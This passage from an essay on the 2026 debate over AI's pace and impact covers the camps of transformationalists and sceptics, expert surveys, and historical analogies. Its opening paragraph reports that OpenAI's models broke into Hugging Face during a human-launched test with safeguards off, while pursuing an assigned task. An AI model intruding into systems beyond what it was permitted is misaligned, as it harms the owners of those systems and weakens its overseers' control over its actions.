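People commenting in 2026 mostly agree on what happened. Marcus accepts that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but points out that a human launched the test and that the usual safeguards were off. Brian Jackson, a research director interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), adds that the models were pursuing a task people had given them and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Altman and Quiggin both think AI is transforming coding, but they disagree about what usually follows such a change.

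Fisher and Severini had described this kind of dispute in January 2025, dividing the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and sceptics. They argue that the two camps disagree mainly about three things: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and how anyone would recognise it, how far ahead it is sensible to predict, and whether innovation tends to compound, hold steady or stall. Technical knowledge doesn't settle any of these questions. Even surveys of experts may build in the assumptions they seem to test. Bostrom used such surveys in 2014 to argue that human-level AI was likely by mid-century, but only 31 percent of the people invited had answered, and most of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' organisers had run.

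Their account fits Kurzweil and Modis very well, since they looked at much the same data and disagreed over when the curve would bend. It fits the arguments of late 2026 less well. Whether AI could produce important new mathematics was a question about technology, and results such as the one on matrix multiplication have answered it. How much AI speeds up AI research is also a question about technology, and METR and its critics are arguing over measurements. Assumptions about history matter most where there are no measurements, as when Altman infers from the aftermath of the Industrial Revolution that people will find new things to do and want. The handloom weavers of the 1830s, whose trade collapsed within their lifetimes, might have drawn a different lesson from the same events.
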